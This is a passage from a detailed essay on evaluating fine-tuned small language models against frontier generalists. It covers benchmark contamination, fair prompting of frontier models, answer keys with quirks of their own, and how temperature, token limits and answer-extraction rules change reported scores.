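| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 | −2.9 | 2.9 |
| II-Thought | R1-Distill-1.5B | +3.3 | +1.7 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | −10.9 | 2.3 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | −7.2 | 2.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| OpenThinker (SFT) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 | +0.5 | 2.8 |

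The last column estimates how much luck in the runs could have affected the change. It combines the published standard deviations of the four average scores behind each row:

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2 + s_4^2}{10}}$$

A change smaller than about twice this figure could easily be chance.

By this measure, there is good evidence that LIMR and Oat-Zero overfit. LIMR's gain on the 2024 exam disappeared in 2025, a change of nearly five standard errors. It scored almost twice as high as the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model in 2024 (30.7 against 15.7), but lower in 2025 (7.8 against 10.7).

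The evidence of overfitting is much weaker for FastCuRL and II-Thought, which Hochlehnert and colleagues also describe as overfitted because their gains did not carry over significantly to 2025. A gain can lose statistical significance from one year to the next without changing much, and FastCuRL's fell by only one standard error and II-Thought's by half of one. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero, which also used reinforcement learning, kept nearly all of their gains.

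Hochlehnert and colleagues find that SFT generalises better, and OpenThinker's scores fit that finding. But OpenThinker learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, so it differs from LIMR in both training data and training method. Comparing the two models therefore can't show that the training method alone explains the difference in their scores.

The standard errors don't account for luck in which problems were on the exam. Each exam has only 30 problems, so LIMR's ten-point gain amounts to three more problems solved in a typical run, and the gain might have been smaller on a different 30. Oat-Zero's similar result adds only a little reassurance, because Oat-Zero started from the same model and was tested on the same problems.

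Contamination may explain why these two models lost their gains. Qwen2.5-Math came out between the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. If the 2024 problems were in its training data, reinforcement learning may have made it better at recalling their solutions, which would not help on the 2025 exam. That would also explain why the untuned Qwen model fell from 20.7% to 8.7%. But the 2025 exam may just have been too hard for it, since 8.7% is fewer than three problems out of 30. LIMR did improve elsewhere, from 64.3% to 76.5% on MATH500 and from 29.0% to 39.3% on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, but those benchmarks also predate the Qwen model. Scores alone can't show whether contamination is the cause, which would take a search of the training data like the one Spiesberger and colleagues made for Olmo 3.

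Chen and colleagues also used Qwen models, and they argue that leakage can't explain their results because tuning still raised the scores. This doesn't follow, because training can make a model more reliable at recalling something it has partly memorised, just as it can strengthen a real skill.

VibeThinker-3B narrowly beat Gemini 3 Pro on AIME26, but the exam had been public for months when the VibeThinker report appeared. The problems were new to the model only if its developers had stopped collecting training data before the exam.

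### A new format: the same job with different markers

*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with a leading proprietary one, both inside and outside the fine-tuned model's training distribution. Each model scores other models' answers from 1 to 5, using the instruction, a reference answer and a marking guide. The team used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 such judgements, originally in English, together with Spanish and Basque translations.

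They tested it on two benchmarks. RECON was made in much the same way as the training data. GPT-4o wrote the marking guides, then wrote answers meant to earn each score. For FLASK, three people marked each answer, and their most common score counts as correct. The figures below are correlations with the correct scores on the English versions, where 1 means the scores follow the same pattern perfectly and 0 means they share no pattern.

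| Test | 8B model, untuned | 8B model, tuned | GPT-5.2, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECON | 0.526 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| FLASK | 0.301 | 0.393 | 0.684 |

Tuning brought the small model level with GPT-5.2 on RECON but closed less than a quarter of the gap on FLASK. The tuned model's correlation on FLASK improved, but its average squared error rose from 3.16 to 3.84. That is equivalent to being off by about two points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.2 points for GPT-5.2. The error was this large partly because the tuned judges gave too many 1s and 5s.

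The same training did more harm to a larger model. A 70-billion-parameter version improved on RECON, but its correlation on FLASK fell from 0.594 to 0.440. In another comparison, the paper reports 0.524 for the untuned version, which would make the loss smaller. The tuned model gave the top score more often with each pass through the training data. Testers who tune a large open model to stand in for a closed frontier system should therefore include the untuned version in the comparison, at least on unfamiliar tests.

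FLASK and RECON differ in both their questions and who marked the answers, so the experiment can't show which difference made the tuned model do worse. RECON may also favour GPT-5.2, because an older model from the same company wrote RECON's answers. But the FLASK result is the relevant one for a company that wants software to agree with human markers, and the tuned model is far behind on FLASK.

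A test outside the training distribution shows the effect of tuning only if the untuned model is tested too. Chen and colleagues rewrote MATH problems so that each contained a false rule, such as a changed order of arithmetic operations, and counted an answer as correct only if it followed the new rule. Their tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. They take this as evidence that the model reproduces learned material instead of reasoning. That may well be true, but their main comparison includes no untuned model, and an untuned model's score might have fallen just as far.

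### New domains: predicting what people choose

The most detailed evidence comes from psychology. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tuned fourteen models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to predict people's choices in experiments. Their work follows up on Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model that another team had tuned for the same purpose on the same data. The dataset, Psych-101, records 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In many of these, a participant chooses repeatedly between options, such as slot machines with unknown payouts. The model reads the instructions and everything the participant has seen and done so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

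Oh and Gobet score these predictions in nats. If a model gave probability $p$ to the choice that the person actually made, its error on that choice is

$$-\ln p$$

nats, and its score is the average over many choices, so lower is better. A model that guesses between two options gives each a probability of 0.5 and scores 0.693. A model that always gives the right option 0.6 scores 0.511. An improvement of 0.1 nats means that the probability given to the actual choice is typically about 10% higher, for example 0.55 instead of 0.50.

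The first test used a held-out split, with new participants in familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet concentrate on eight models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, and tuning improved these by 0.188 nats on average. Size barely mattered after tuning, with only 0.028 nats between the best and the worst. The tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.528 (lower is better), far ahead of the untuned Qwen3-14B at 0.647 and practically level with Centaur, which scored 0.524 and is more than a hundred times larger.

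The second test used 18 experiments that were not in the training data. On these, the gap between the best and worst of the eight models widened to 0.244 nats. The table gives the benefit of a tenfold increase in size, in nats:

| Test | Qwen3, before tuning | Qwen3, after tuning | Llama, before tuning | Llama, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.177 | 0.026 |
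| New experiments | 0.118 | 0.104 | 0.204 | 0.172 |

After tuning, a Qwen3 model ten times larger than another gives the actual choice a probability about 1% higher in familiar experiments and 11% higher in new ones. Tuning therefore made size look almost irrelevant only on tests that resembled the training.

The ranking of small tuned models against larger untuned ones also changed on new experiments. All fourteen tuned models beat the untuned Qwen3-14B on familiar experiments, but only the tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters beat it on new ones. The tuned 0.6-billion-parameter model led it by 0.119 nats on familiar experiments but trailed it by about 0.05 nats on new ones.

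The number of tuned models that beat the untuned one depends on how the experiments are averaged. Three of the 18 experiments ask participants for numerical ratings, and two of those produce errors large enough to weigh heavily in the average. Without these three, at least five of the fourteen tuned models beat the untuned one, which is still far from all of them.

Tuning improved the average score of each of the eight models in the new experiments. The smallest Qwen3 model, for example, improved from 1.03 to 0.92. Some of what the models learned therefore carried over, but not enough for the smaller ones to make up for their size.

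The results by type of experiment show where the advantage carried over. Each score is the share of the possible improvement over guessing that a model achieves, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

| New experiments | Tuned Qwen3-0.6B | Untuned Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between uncertain rewards (4) | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Planning over several steps (2) | 0.56 | 0.53 |
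| Single decisions (2) | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Other, mostly language and perception (7) | 0.28 | 0.41 |

The small model kept its lead, sometimes barely, in new experiments of the kinds that dominate Psych-101, such as slot-machine tasks. It lost badly on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where a larger model's knowledge of language presumably helps. An experiment can be new to the model without coming from a new domain, so testing only on slot-machine tasks would have wrongly suggested that the advantage generalises.

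The tuned models used the content of the experiments, not just the pattern of earlier choices. Critics of Centaur had argued that such models can predict a choice from that pattern without using the task content. Oh and Gobet tested this by replacing what participants saw and were told with vague placeholders such as "a shape", while keeping the layout and the earlier choices. Averaged over 27 experiments, the models then did worse than guessing. A model can apparently use the right information and still be limited to the kinds of task it trained on.

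Specialising also weakened some of the models' other abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 25 percentage points in the smallest Qwen3 model and by 12 in the largest, while performance on most language tasks hardly changed.

The study shows that a small model can beat a larger one by a wide margin on a held-out split but lose to it on new tasks. It used supervised fine-tuning, so models trained by reinforcement learning might behave differently. It also didn't include a frontier generalist, which might not do better than Qwen3-14B on the new experiments. Oh and Gobet cite evidence that training a raw model to be an assistant makes it worse at predicting human behaviour.

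### How far can narrow training reach?

Chen and colleagues found a similar decline with reinforcement learning. They pooled 44,785 problems from their four benchmarks and used software to place problems with similar meanings close together. They trained each model on 2,000 problems from one small region, then tested it on five sets of 80 problems, each further from that region than the last. Compared with its score before training, the 7-billion-parameter model rose by 7.25, 6.50, 5.00 and 1.25 points on the first four sets and fell by 2.50 on the fifth. The 3-billion-parameter model rose by 2.25 and 1.25 points on the first two sets, did not change on the third, and fell by 1.00 and 3.75 on the last two.

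With 80 problems, a loss of 2.50 points is two problems, which is too few to support the paper's description of the last figures as a collapse below the untuned model. The steady decline in both models is better evidence than the negative numbers at the end. The 7-billion-parameter model kept more than two-thirds of its gain through the third set.

Models seem to transfer better from hard problems to easy ones than the reverse. When Chen and colleagues trained models on single difficulty levels of MATH, those trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, but those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. Their average scores across all levels were nearly the same, so the average alone would have hidden this difference.

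*Mirage or Method?* finds that training on a single example or with inaccurate rewards helps only where a model is already strong, while ordinary reinforcement learning also works on tasks where the model starts out weak. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach unfamiliar tasks when it trains on them, which is different from a gain on one task carrying over to another. The finding on inaccurate rewards is also a reason to distrust a recipe that succeeds with poor rewards on a single benchmark, since it may fail on a task that is harder for the original model.

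Some direct evidence of transfer comes from software tool use. Moore (2026), in *Journal Club*, summarises *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, a paper by researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to break a request into steps and choose a suitable tool for each from a list of descriptions. On ToolBench, the benchmark they trained for, the 8-billion-parameter model chose exactly the right set of tools in 41.5% of cases, up from 36.2% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Llama-4-Maverick, a general-purpose model with 402 billion parameters, did so in 30.6% of cases with the best prompting method they tried.

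The trained models also worked with other collections of tools on three further benchmarks, without more training. That is plausible for this job because the model reads a description of each tool, so it doesn't need to have seen the tool before. But these benchmarks change the tools but keep the same job, so they are closer to a new format than to a new domain. Moore reports that performance varied between them and gives no scores, so it is unclear how well the models' skill transferred. The comparison with Llama-4-Maverick also can't show whether the small models would beat a current frontier generalist on the new tools, or even on ToolBench.

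## Was the frontier system given a fair attempt?

How well a frontier generalist does on a test depends partly on how well someone has explained the task to it. Researchers use the word "elicitation" for the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance, whether through prompts, examples, tools, time to reason or training. In comparisons with tuned models, that effort is often very unequal. Christou and Tsoumakas trained each of their small models on up to 200,000 labelled examples of relation extraction. They gave GPT-5.4 a sentence, the two things in it to relate and a list of permitted labels. A lead won in this way reflects both what training added to the small model and what the prompt left out for the large one. (In tests for dangerous abilities, the same shortfall makes a model look safer than it is.)

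### What can differ

Suppose that the firm with the invoices spends five minutes writing a prompt for a frontier generalist. Its score could suffer in several ways:

| What the generalist may lack | Why its score falls | On the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | It answers a slightly different question from the one the markers had in mind | The prompt asks for "the category", but the markers wanted the category of the largest item |
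| Label definitions | It has to guess from a label's name what the label covers | A software subscription could be "IT" or "Services" |
| Worked examples | Nothing in the prompt shows the habits that nobody wrote down | The firm has always booked courier fees under "Travel" |
| Tools | It estimates what a program could calculate | The invoice has forty lines in three currencies |
| Reasoning budget | It answers without working through the hard cases | The invoice mixes repairs with new equipment |
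| Room for output | The software cuts the answer off before the label appears | The model starts by explaining its choice |
| Retries | A failed connection counts as a wrong answer | A busy server returns nothing |

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Christou and Tsoumakas retried failed requests up to six times and lost only one of roughly 280,000. Worked examples take more thought, because the tester has to decide how many to include and which ones.

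### How far can examples in the prompt go?

Labelled examples in the prompt sometimes substitute well for training. In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 10 to 20 well-chosen examples in its prompt beat a fine-tuned specialist by 1% at sorting software requirements into two types. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compares prompting with fine-tuning using the same few labelled texts. Prompting did much better with two or three examples per category, but its advantage shrank or reversed as the number of examples grew.

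Testing a language model with only one example may underestimate what it can do. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotions, performance rose sharply between 16 and 32 examples, and tasks with many categories needed more examples than yes-or-no tasks. In *MELABenchv1* (2025), giving language models a single example narrowed their gap to fine-tuned models on Maltese tasks. The gap nearly closed for judging sentiment but stayed large on most tasks.

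The best control of this kind is in *OraclePhys* (2026). Li, Song and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to read a description of a steel building frame and work out which storey deforms most under a sideways load. They trained it on about 4,000 structures, with answers from a standard engineering simulation. Claude Opus 4.8 had no examples at first, and on the harder set of structures it picked the right storey about half the time, roughly as often as a simple 30-line formula. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was unequal, so they added 32 solved structures to Claude's prompt. Claude still did no better than the formula, and the tuned model led by 30 percentage points.

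This is good evidence that training gave the small model something that 32 examples could not give Claude. The simulation determines the right answer, so the scores don't depend on anyone's marking habits. But Li and colleagues did not try hundreds of examples or let Claude use tools. They expect that a model with tools would probably solve the task, but argue that knowledge in a tool is different from knowledge in the model's weights. That is a fair reason to leave tools out of a study of what training teaches, but not out of an engineering firm's choice between the two systems, since the firm could easily give Claude the simulation software.

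Giving every model the same prompt can also make the comparison unfair. When Li and colleagues put two worked examples in front of each question, the score of a version of their tuned model fell from 0.86 to 0.74 on the easier structures, because it had been trained on questions without examples. Christou and Tsoumakas found that listing the permitted labels lowered their tuned models' scores by 3.2 points on average. Those models had already learned the labels, but GPT-5.4 could get them only from the prompt. It is fairer to give each system the prompt that suits it best and to report how much work went into finding it.

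### Bridgewater's document filter

Bridgewater put real work into prompting the frontier models. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, written by Bridgewater researchers and published in June 2026, covers six tasks from investors' daily work, including deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and where the boilerplate begins in an email. An answer counts as correct if it agrees with Bridgewater's investors.

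| System | Average accuracy over six tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Frontier models, prompt that only states the task | about 50 |
| Frontier models, with instructions by Bridgewater's experts | mid-70s |
| Best frontier model, best prompt | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, before tuning | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, after a standard form of RLVR | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, after the final training recipe | 84.7 |

Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies the best frontier model as GPT-5.5.

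The tuned model leads by about 35 points when the frontier models get a bare prompt. Better prompting closes about 28 of those points and leaves 6.5. This split is approximate because the bare-prompt score of 50% is an average over several versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT, while the better-prompt score of 78.2% belongs to the best single model. Still, the typical frontier model gained around 25 points from better prompting. If the researchers had tested only the bare prompt, as many do, they could have reported a lead more than five times as large, mostly due to the prompt.

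Much of the improvement came from explaining what the firm wanted. An article about a small company's stock market debut is clearly about finance, but it doesn't interest an investor who follows whole economies. The experts therefore replaced a yes-or-no question about relevance with three labels: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. They also tried software that automatically searches for better prompts, but it added nothing.

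The tuned model needed just as much care. After a standard form of RLVR it scored 73.5%, less than the best frontier model with a good prompt, so a team that stopped there would have concluded that prompting beats tuning. The researchers then changed the order in which they trained the model on the six tasks, the formula for updating it, and the way they kept it close to an earlier version of itself. Leaving out any one of these changes cut the final accuracy to between 72% and 75%.

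### What do the last 6.5 points measure?

For Bridgewater, the 6.5 points are a real gain. The tuned model makes about 30% fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5 and costs less than a thirteenth as much per task. It also passes 80%, the level at which the firm's investors would trust it. It is less clear that the model understands financial documents better, because the answer key records one firm's judgement. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the firm's own version of the article, credits "proprietary investor-taste labels" for the result. A good analyst at another firm might disagree with some of those labels too.

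Thinking Machines does not report two measurements that would help: how often two Bridgewater investors agree with each other, and how an experienced outsider would score with the same instructions that GPT-5.5 received. If the investors agree on only 85% of documents, the tuned model is already about as accurate as the answer key can measure. If the outsider also got 78%, the remaining gap would mostly come from not knowing the firm.

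The researchers dispute the suggestion that a better prompt would close the gap. They argue that a prompt can convey only what an expert can put into words, and that the judgements that matter most are often the hardest to explain. Their investors find the tasks trivial but struggle to describe how they decide. The failure of automatic prompt search fits this argument.

The argument is plausible, but it only covers instructions. Examples can also convey judgement that nobody has written down, which is why fine-tuning works, and a prompt has room for dozens of labelled documents. The article doesn't mention giving the frontier models any, though the researchers may have done so, since some automatic methods add examples. The experts' instructions also closed most of the original gap, so much of the firm's judgement could be put into words.

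The six tasks may not all depend on an investor's taste, either. Three of them require the model to find the exact place where one kind of text ends and another begins, and one of these also requires a label for the document. The improvements to the training recipe raised average accuracy over all six tasks by 11 points. On the other three tasks, which require a judgement about relevance or meaning, F1 rose by only 4 points. (F1 is a score that falls when a model misses relevant documents or flags irrelevant ones.) The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that a good part of the late improvement came from finding boundaries. Finding boundaries might depend less on an instinct for markets than on conventions, such as whether a disclaimer's heading counts as boilerplate. A prompt could explain these conventions in a sentence or two.

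The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the comparison isn't independent, because both companies have a commercial interest in the result. It also notes that the right answers were never public. GPT-5.5 therefore could not have learned Bridgewater's preferences from its training data.

### Relation extraction without examples

In Christou and Tsoumakas's study, the frontier models got much less help. These are the average F1 scores over seven general test sets:

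| Model | Examples in the prompt | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters, tuned | 2 | 0.844 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters, tuned | 2 | 0.828 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters, tuned | 0 | 0.821 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.662 |

The two best tuned models had two solved examples in each prompt, and the frontier models had none. Christou and Tsoumakas therefore added a control, the 3-billion-parameter model in the third row, which they tuned and tested with no examples in its prompts. It still beat both frontier models on all seven test sets, so the examples did not cause the tuned models' lead. We still don't know how much examples would have helped GPT-5.4, because Christou and Tsoumakas ran no frontier model with them. Their title does describe the frontier models as "zero-shot", meaning that they were given no examples, but readers can easily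 drop that qualification when they repeat the result.

Such a baseline would have been feasible. Christou and Tsoumakas cite earlier work in which well-chosen examples improved GPT models' relation extraction, and other work in which adding annotation guidelines to the prompt helped. *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a prompt with one example per relation as a baseline on a version of TACRED, one of the seven test sets.

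The frontier models also had little room to reason. The software limited each answer to 64 tokens and left the reasoning effort at its default, which for GPT-5.4 was none. Sixty-four tokens is enough for a label but not for any reasoning. The limit may also explain why fewer than 11% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were valid labels, which led Christou and Tsoumakas to drop it from the comparison. That model reasons before it answers, so it could have used up its 64 tokens before reaching a label.

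Another problem concerns sentences in which the two things have no relation. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the relations a model reports that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the true relations that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In TACRED, 78.6% of the test items have no relation, so false alarms can lower F1 a lot. A model that found every true relation but also reported a relation in 30% of the items that have none would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.48 and an F1 of 0.64.

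The prompt required GPT-5.4 to choose exactly one label from the list. But in the processed versions of TACRED and another test set, GIDS, the label for "no relation" is an empty string. If Christou and Tsoumakas built the list as they describe, the correct answer to most TACRED questions was not visible among the options. GPT-5.4 would have got credit for answering "none", but that answer would have violated the prompt. The tuned models, by contrast, had been trained on thousands of examples with a blank answer.

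This can't explain the overall result. On the five other test sets, the best tuned model averages 0.873 and GPT-5.4 averages 0.706, a slightly larger lead than on all seven. It matters more for GIDS, where the lead is small. When Christou and Tsoumakas first tested the frontier models on only a sample of GIDS, those models seemed to be ahead. On the full test set of 5,663 items, the two best tuned models scored 0.844 and 0.883, against 0.799 for Claude and 0.791 for GPT-5.4. However, the tuned model without examples leads Claude by only two points, and almost a quarter of the GIDS items have the blank label, so a clearer prompt might reverse the ranking again.

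### When the answer key has habits of its own

On some of these test sets, knowing how the answer key works helps a model more than understanding the text does. The clearest case is CoNLL04, whose five relations correspond exactly to the types of the two entities, such as a person and a place. The prompt states these types, so a lookup table with no language model would score 1.000, as Christou and Tsoumakas point out. Their best tuned model scores 0.995 and GPT-5.4 scores 0.926. GPT-5.4 was given the same types but was not told that they determine the relation.

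The two literary test sets show how labels written by a model can put a frontier system at a disadvantage. On Biographical, which people annotated, the best tuned model leads GPT-5.4 by 0.917 to 0.832. On PG-Fiction, which GPT-4o annotated, it leads by 0.749 to 0.324. PG-Fiction is also harder, with 137 relations instead of nine, so the labelling can't explain all of the difference. But GPT-4o was supposed to use a fixed set of 48 relations and invented 90 more. These account for only 2.3% of the relations in the test, yet all of them were included in the list of permitted labels. When Christou and Tsoumakas scored only the intended relations, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.440 while the tuned model's score barely changed. GPT-5.4 had apparently been choosing the invented labels far more often than GPT-4o did, whereas the tuned model had learned from its training data that they were rare.

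RoBERTa, an older kind of model released in 2019 with 125 million parameters, averaged 0.826 on the seven general test sets after tuning, level with the half-billion-parameter Qwen model and far ahead of GPT-5.4. Christou and Tsoumakas conclude that the advantage comes from adapting a model to the task. That seems right, and it means the result provides little evidence about recent progress in small language models.

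A frontier model given definitions and a few dozen examples would probably score higher than GPT-5.4 did here, but it is hard to guess whether it would make up 15 points. Li and colleagues gave Claude 32 examples, and that did not close the gap on building frames. However, Claude had to learn some physics from those examples, and a label's meaning is usually easier to convey.

### Does similarity to a reference text reward style?

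Testers can check labels for an exact match, but they have to score free text by how close it comes to a reference answer, and that score can reward the right tone as well as the right content.

*Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (Bissa, Vyas and Jain, 2026) introduces a test of this kind, called PiSAR. A model sees a screenshot of a shop or app, a description of the user and the user's goal, and must write what the user is thinking. The reference answers come from real people. Of the 661 test items, 119 use notes Amazon shoppers made as they browsed, and the other 542 draw on app-store reviews.

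An embedding model from OpenAI turns the model's answer and the reference into lists of 1,536 numbers, $u$ and $v$, such that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned on 13,796 examples averaged 0.783. Given no examples, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.482 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.459. Bissa and colleagues deliberately kept the frontier models' prompt simple and didn't try to improve it.

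The shoppers' notes have a distinctive style. One reads, in full, "check cart". The tuned model wrote "go to cart to check cart" and scored 0.776. A frontier model might instead have written that the shopper wanted to see the total before paying. That could be a better account of the shopper's thinking, but it would probably have scored lower. For another item, two Qwen models with different training data produced the same sentence, and Bissa and colleagues suspect that both had pieced it together from phrases in that data.

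The scores for each kind of text are more informative than single examples:

| Model | Shoppers' notes | App-store reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no examples | 0.405 | 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no examples | 0.343 | 0.485 |
| Qwen, tuned on shoppers' notes only | 0.735 | 0.471 |
| Qwen, tuned on both | 0.800 | 0.779 |

The model trained only on shoppers' notes was far ahead on new notes but slightly behind both frontier models on reviews. If it had learned to understand what users think, some of that understanding should have carried over to reviews. When Bissa and colleagues added reviews to the training data, its score on reviews rose by 0.31. They say this could be because the model learned how reviewers write, or simply because it had 3.4 times as many examples. The second explanation seems less likely to account for most of the gain, since the larger training set raised the score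 on shoppers' notes by only 0.065, even though it contained every note twice.

However, a model that learns how reviewers write can also learn what users tend to care about, such as adverts or crashes. The similarity score can't separate this knowledge from style. Bissa and colleagues argue that the gap is in content, because the frontier models' answers were about as long as the references, but similar length only rules out verbosity. They also cite the share of words that the answer and the reference have in common, on which the tuned model scored 0.417 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.108. That measure depends even more on wording, so it is weak evidence about content.

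Bissa and colleagues call the similarity score a proxy, and accept that it doesn't establish whether a model predicts what users will do. They doubt that better prompts or a different scoring method would close a gap of 0.30. They may be right, but both would be easy to check. Someone could put ten shoppers' notes and ten reviews in GPT-5.5's prompt, ask it to write in the same style, and score it again. If its score rose most of the way to 0.78, the original gap was mostly a difference in style. A score still near 0.5 would be much stronger evidence that the tuned model had learned something about users that GPT-5.5 hadn't, and human judges who didn't know which model wrote which answer could test that directly.

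## How far do sampling settings and test software move the score?

After writing a good prompt, a tester still has to choose how randomly each model picks its words, how much it may write, and how a program will find the answer in the reply. Christou and Tsoumakas, for example, set an output limit of 64 tokens, which may have left Gemini 2.5 Pro no room to name a label. Some of these choices can change a score by more than the lead a paper reports.

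### Temperature and top-p

A model continuing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" might give Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 raises Canberra to 0.78, while a temperature of 2 brings the three probabilities closer together. A second setting, top-p, removes unlikely words. The software goes down the list from the most likely word until the probabilities add up to at least $p$, drops the remaining words and rescales the probabilities of those it kept.

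| Setting | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

A low temperature helps here because the most likely word is the right one. If the model had given Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra 0.3, it would be wrong every time at a temperature of zero and right 30% of the time at 1. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) reports both patterns in real questions. The researchers typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four open models. On nearly every question, the model was either always right at zero and right less often as the temperature rose, or never right at zero and right most often at some higher temperature.

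Small changes in the probability of a bad token matter more in long answers. If each token of a 1,000-token solution has a 0.1% chance of ruining it, only 37% of solutions avoid such an error, compared with 90% if the chance is 0.01%. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because real models sometimes correct their mistakes. Very low temperatures can instead make the model repeat itself until it reaches its output limit. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a heavily compressed 32-billion-parameter model got into loops in 28.8% of its answers at a temperature of zero and 18.0% at 0.6.

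Two testers who report the same temperature and top-p may not have run the same test, because programs can apply the two settings in either order. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) measures the effect of the order for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At a temperature of 1.3, adding top-p raised its score by 9.0 points if the software applied the temperature first and by 30.5 points if it applied top-p first. At 0.7, the order made a difference of only one point.

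### How a right answer gets a wrong mark

An output limit can stop the model before it reaches its answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K's word problems and changed only this limit. With 256 tokens, the model scored 51.6%, and the limit cut off 59% of its replies. With 512 tokens, it scored 92.0%, and raising the limit beyond 1,024 did not improve the score further. When Verma let the model reason before answering with a 256-token limit, it used all the tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%.

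The token limit can also change which model scores highest. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models at seven limits. On GSM8K with 256 tokens, Llama-3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6%. With 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS scored 92.3% and no other model scored above 80.2%. On MATH-500 with 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS led on the full test, but Qwen-3 32B led on the problems that all four models finished, so GPT-OSS's overall lead came partly from its shorter answers.

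Token limits matter for tuned models because training can make a model briefer without making it better. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 62.4 on mathematics tests with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 31.9 with about 2,000. Two versions trained to write less used about 2,000 tokens on average and scored 61.0 and 62.3. A tester with a tight limit could easily mistake that brevity for skill at mathematics. Even with the 32,768 tokens allowed in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), the four reasoning models tested ran out on 7% to 11% of their attempts at AIME problems.

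Chat templates cause a different kind of error. A chat template is the layout used for conversations in a model's training, with markers for whose turn it is. If the test software leaves it out, the model may not treat the question as something to answer. The template can also clash with the scoring method. Some software scores multiple-choice questions by checking which of the letters A to D the model rates as the most likely first token of its reply. This can misjudge a model that tends to open with "The answer is", because its choice comes later. Verma recorded 21.1% on MMLU for a Qwen3 model scored this way with its chat template, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 77.2% when the same model wrote out its answers. The gap between the two methods was 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for it.

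The rule that the test software uses to find the answer in a model's reply can change the score. If a model writes "17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408", a rule that takes the number after the first equals sign marks it wrong, while a rule that takes the last number marks it right. The second rule fails if the model then adds that 408 is a little more than 400. Verma marked one saved set of GSM8K replies with three plausible rules and got scores of 90.4%, 87.9% and 54.6%.

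Extraction errors tend to affect small untuned models most. According to *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a standard pattern-matching rule found no answer in 47.4% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's replies on MMLU-Pro, against 6.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. In another family, Apertus, the larger model failed more often. Where small untuned models do fail more often, the errors inflate the apparent benefit of tuning, as formatting may have done for Preply's model.

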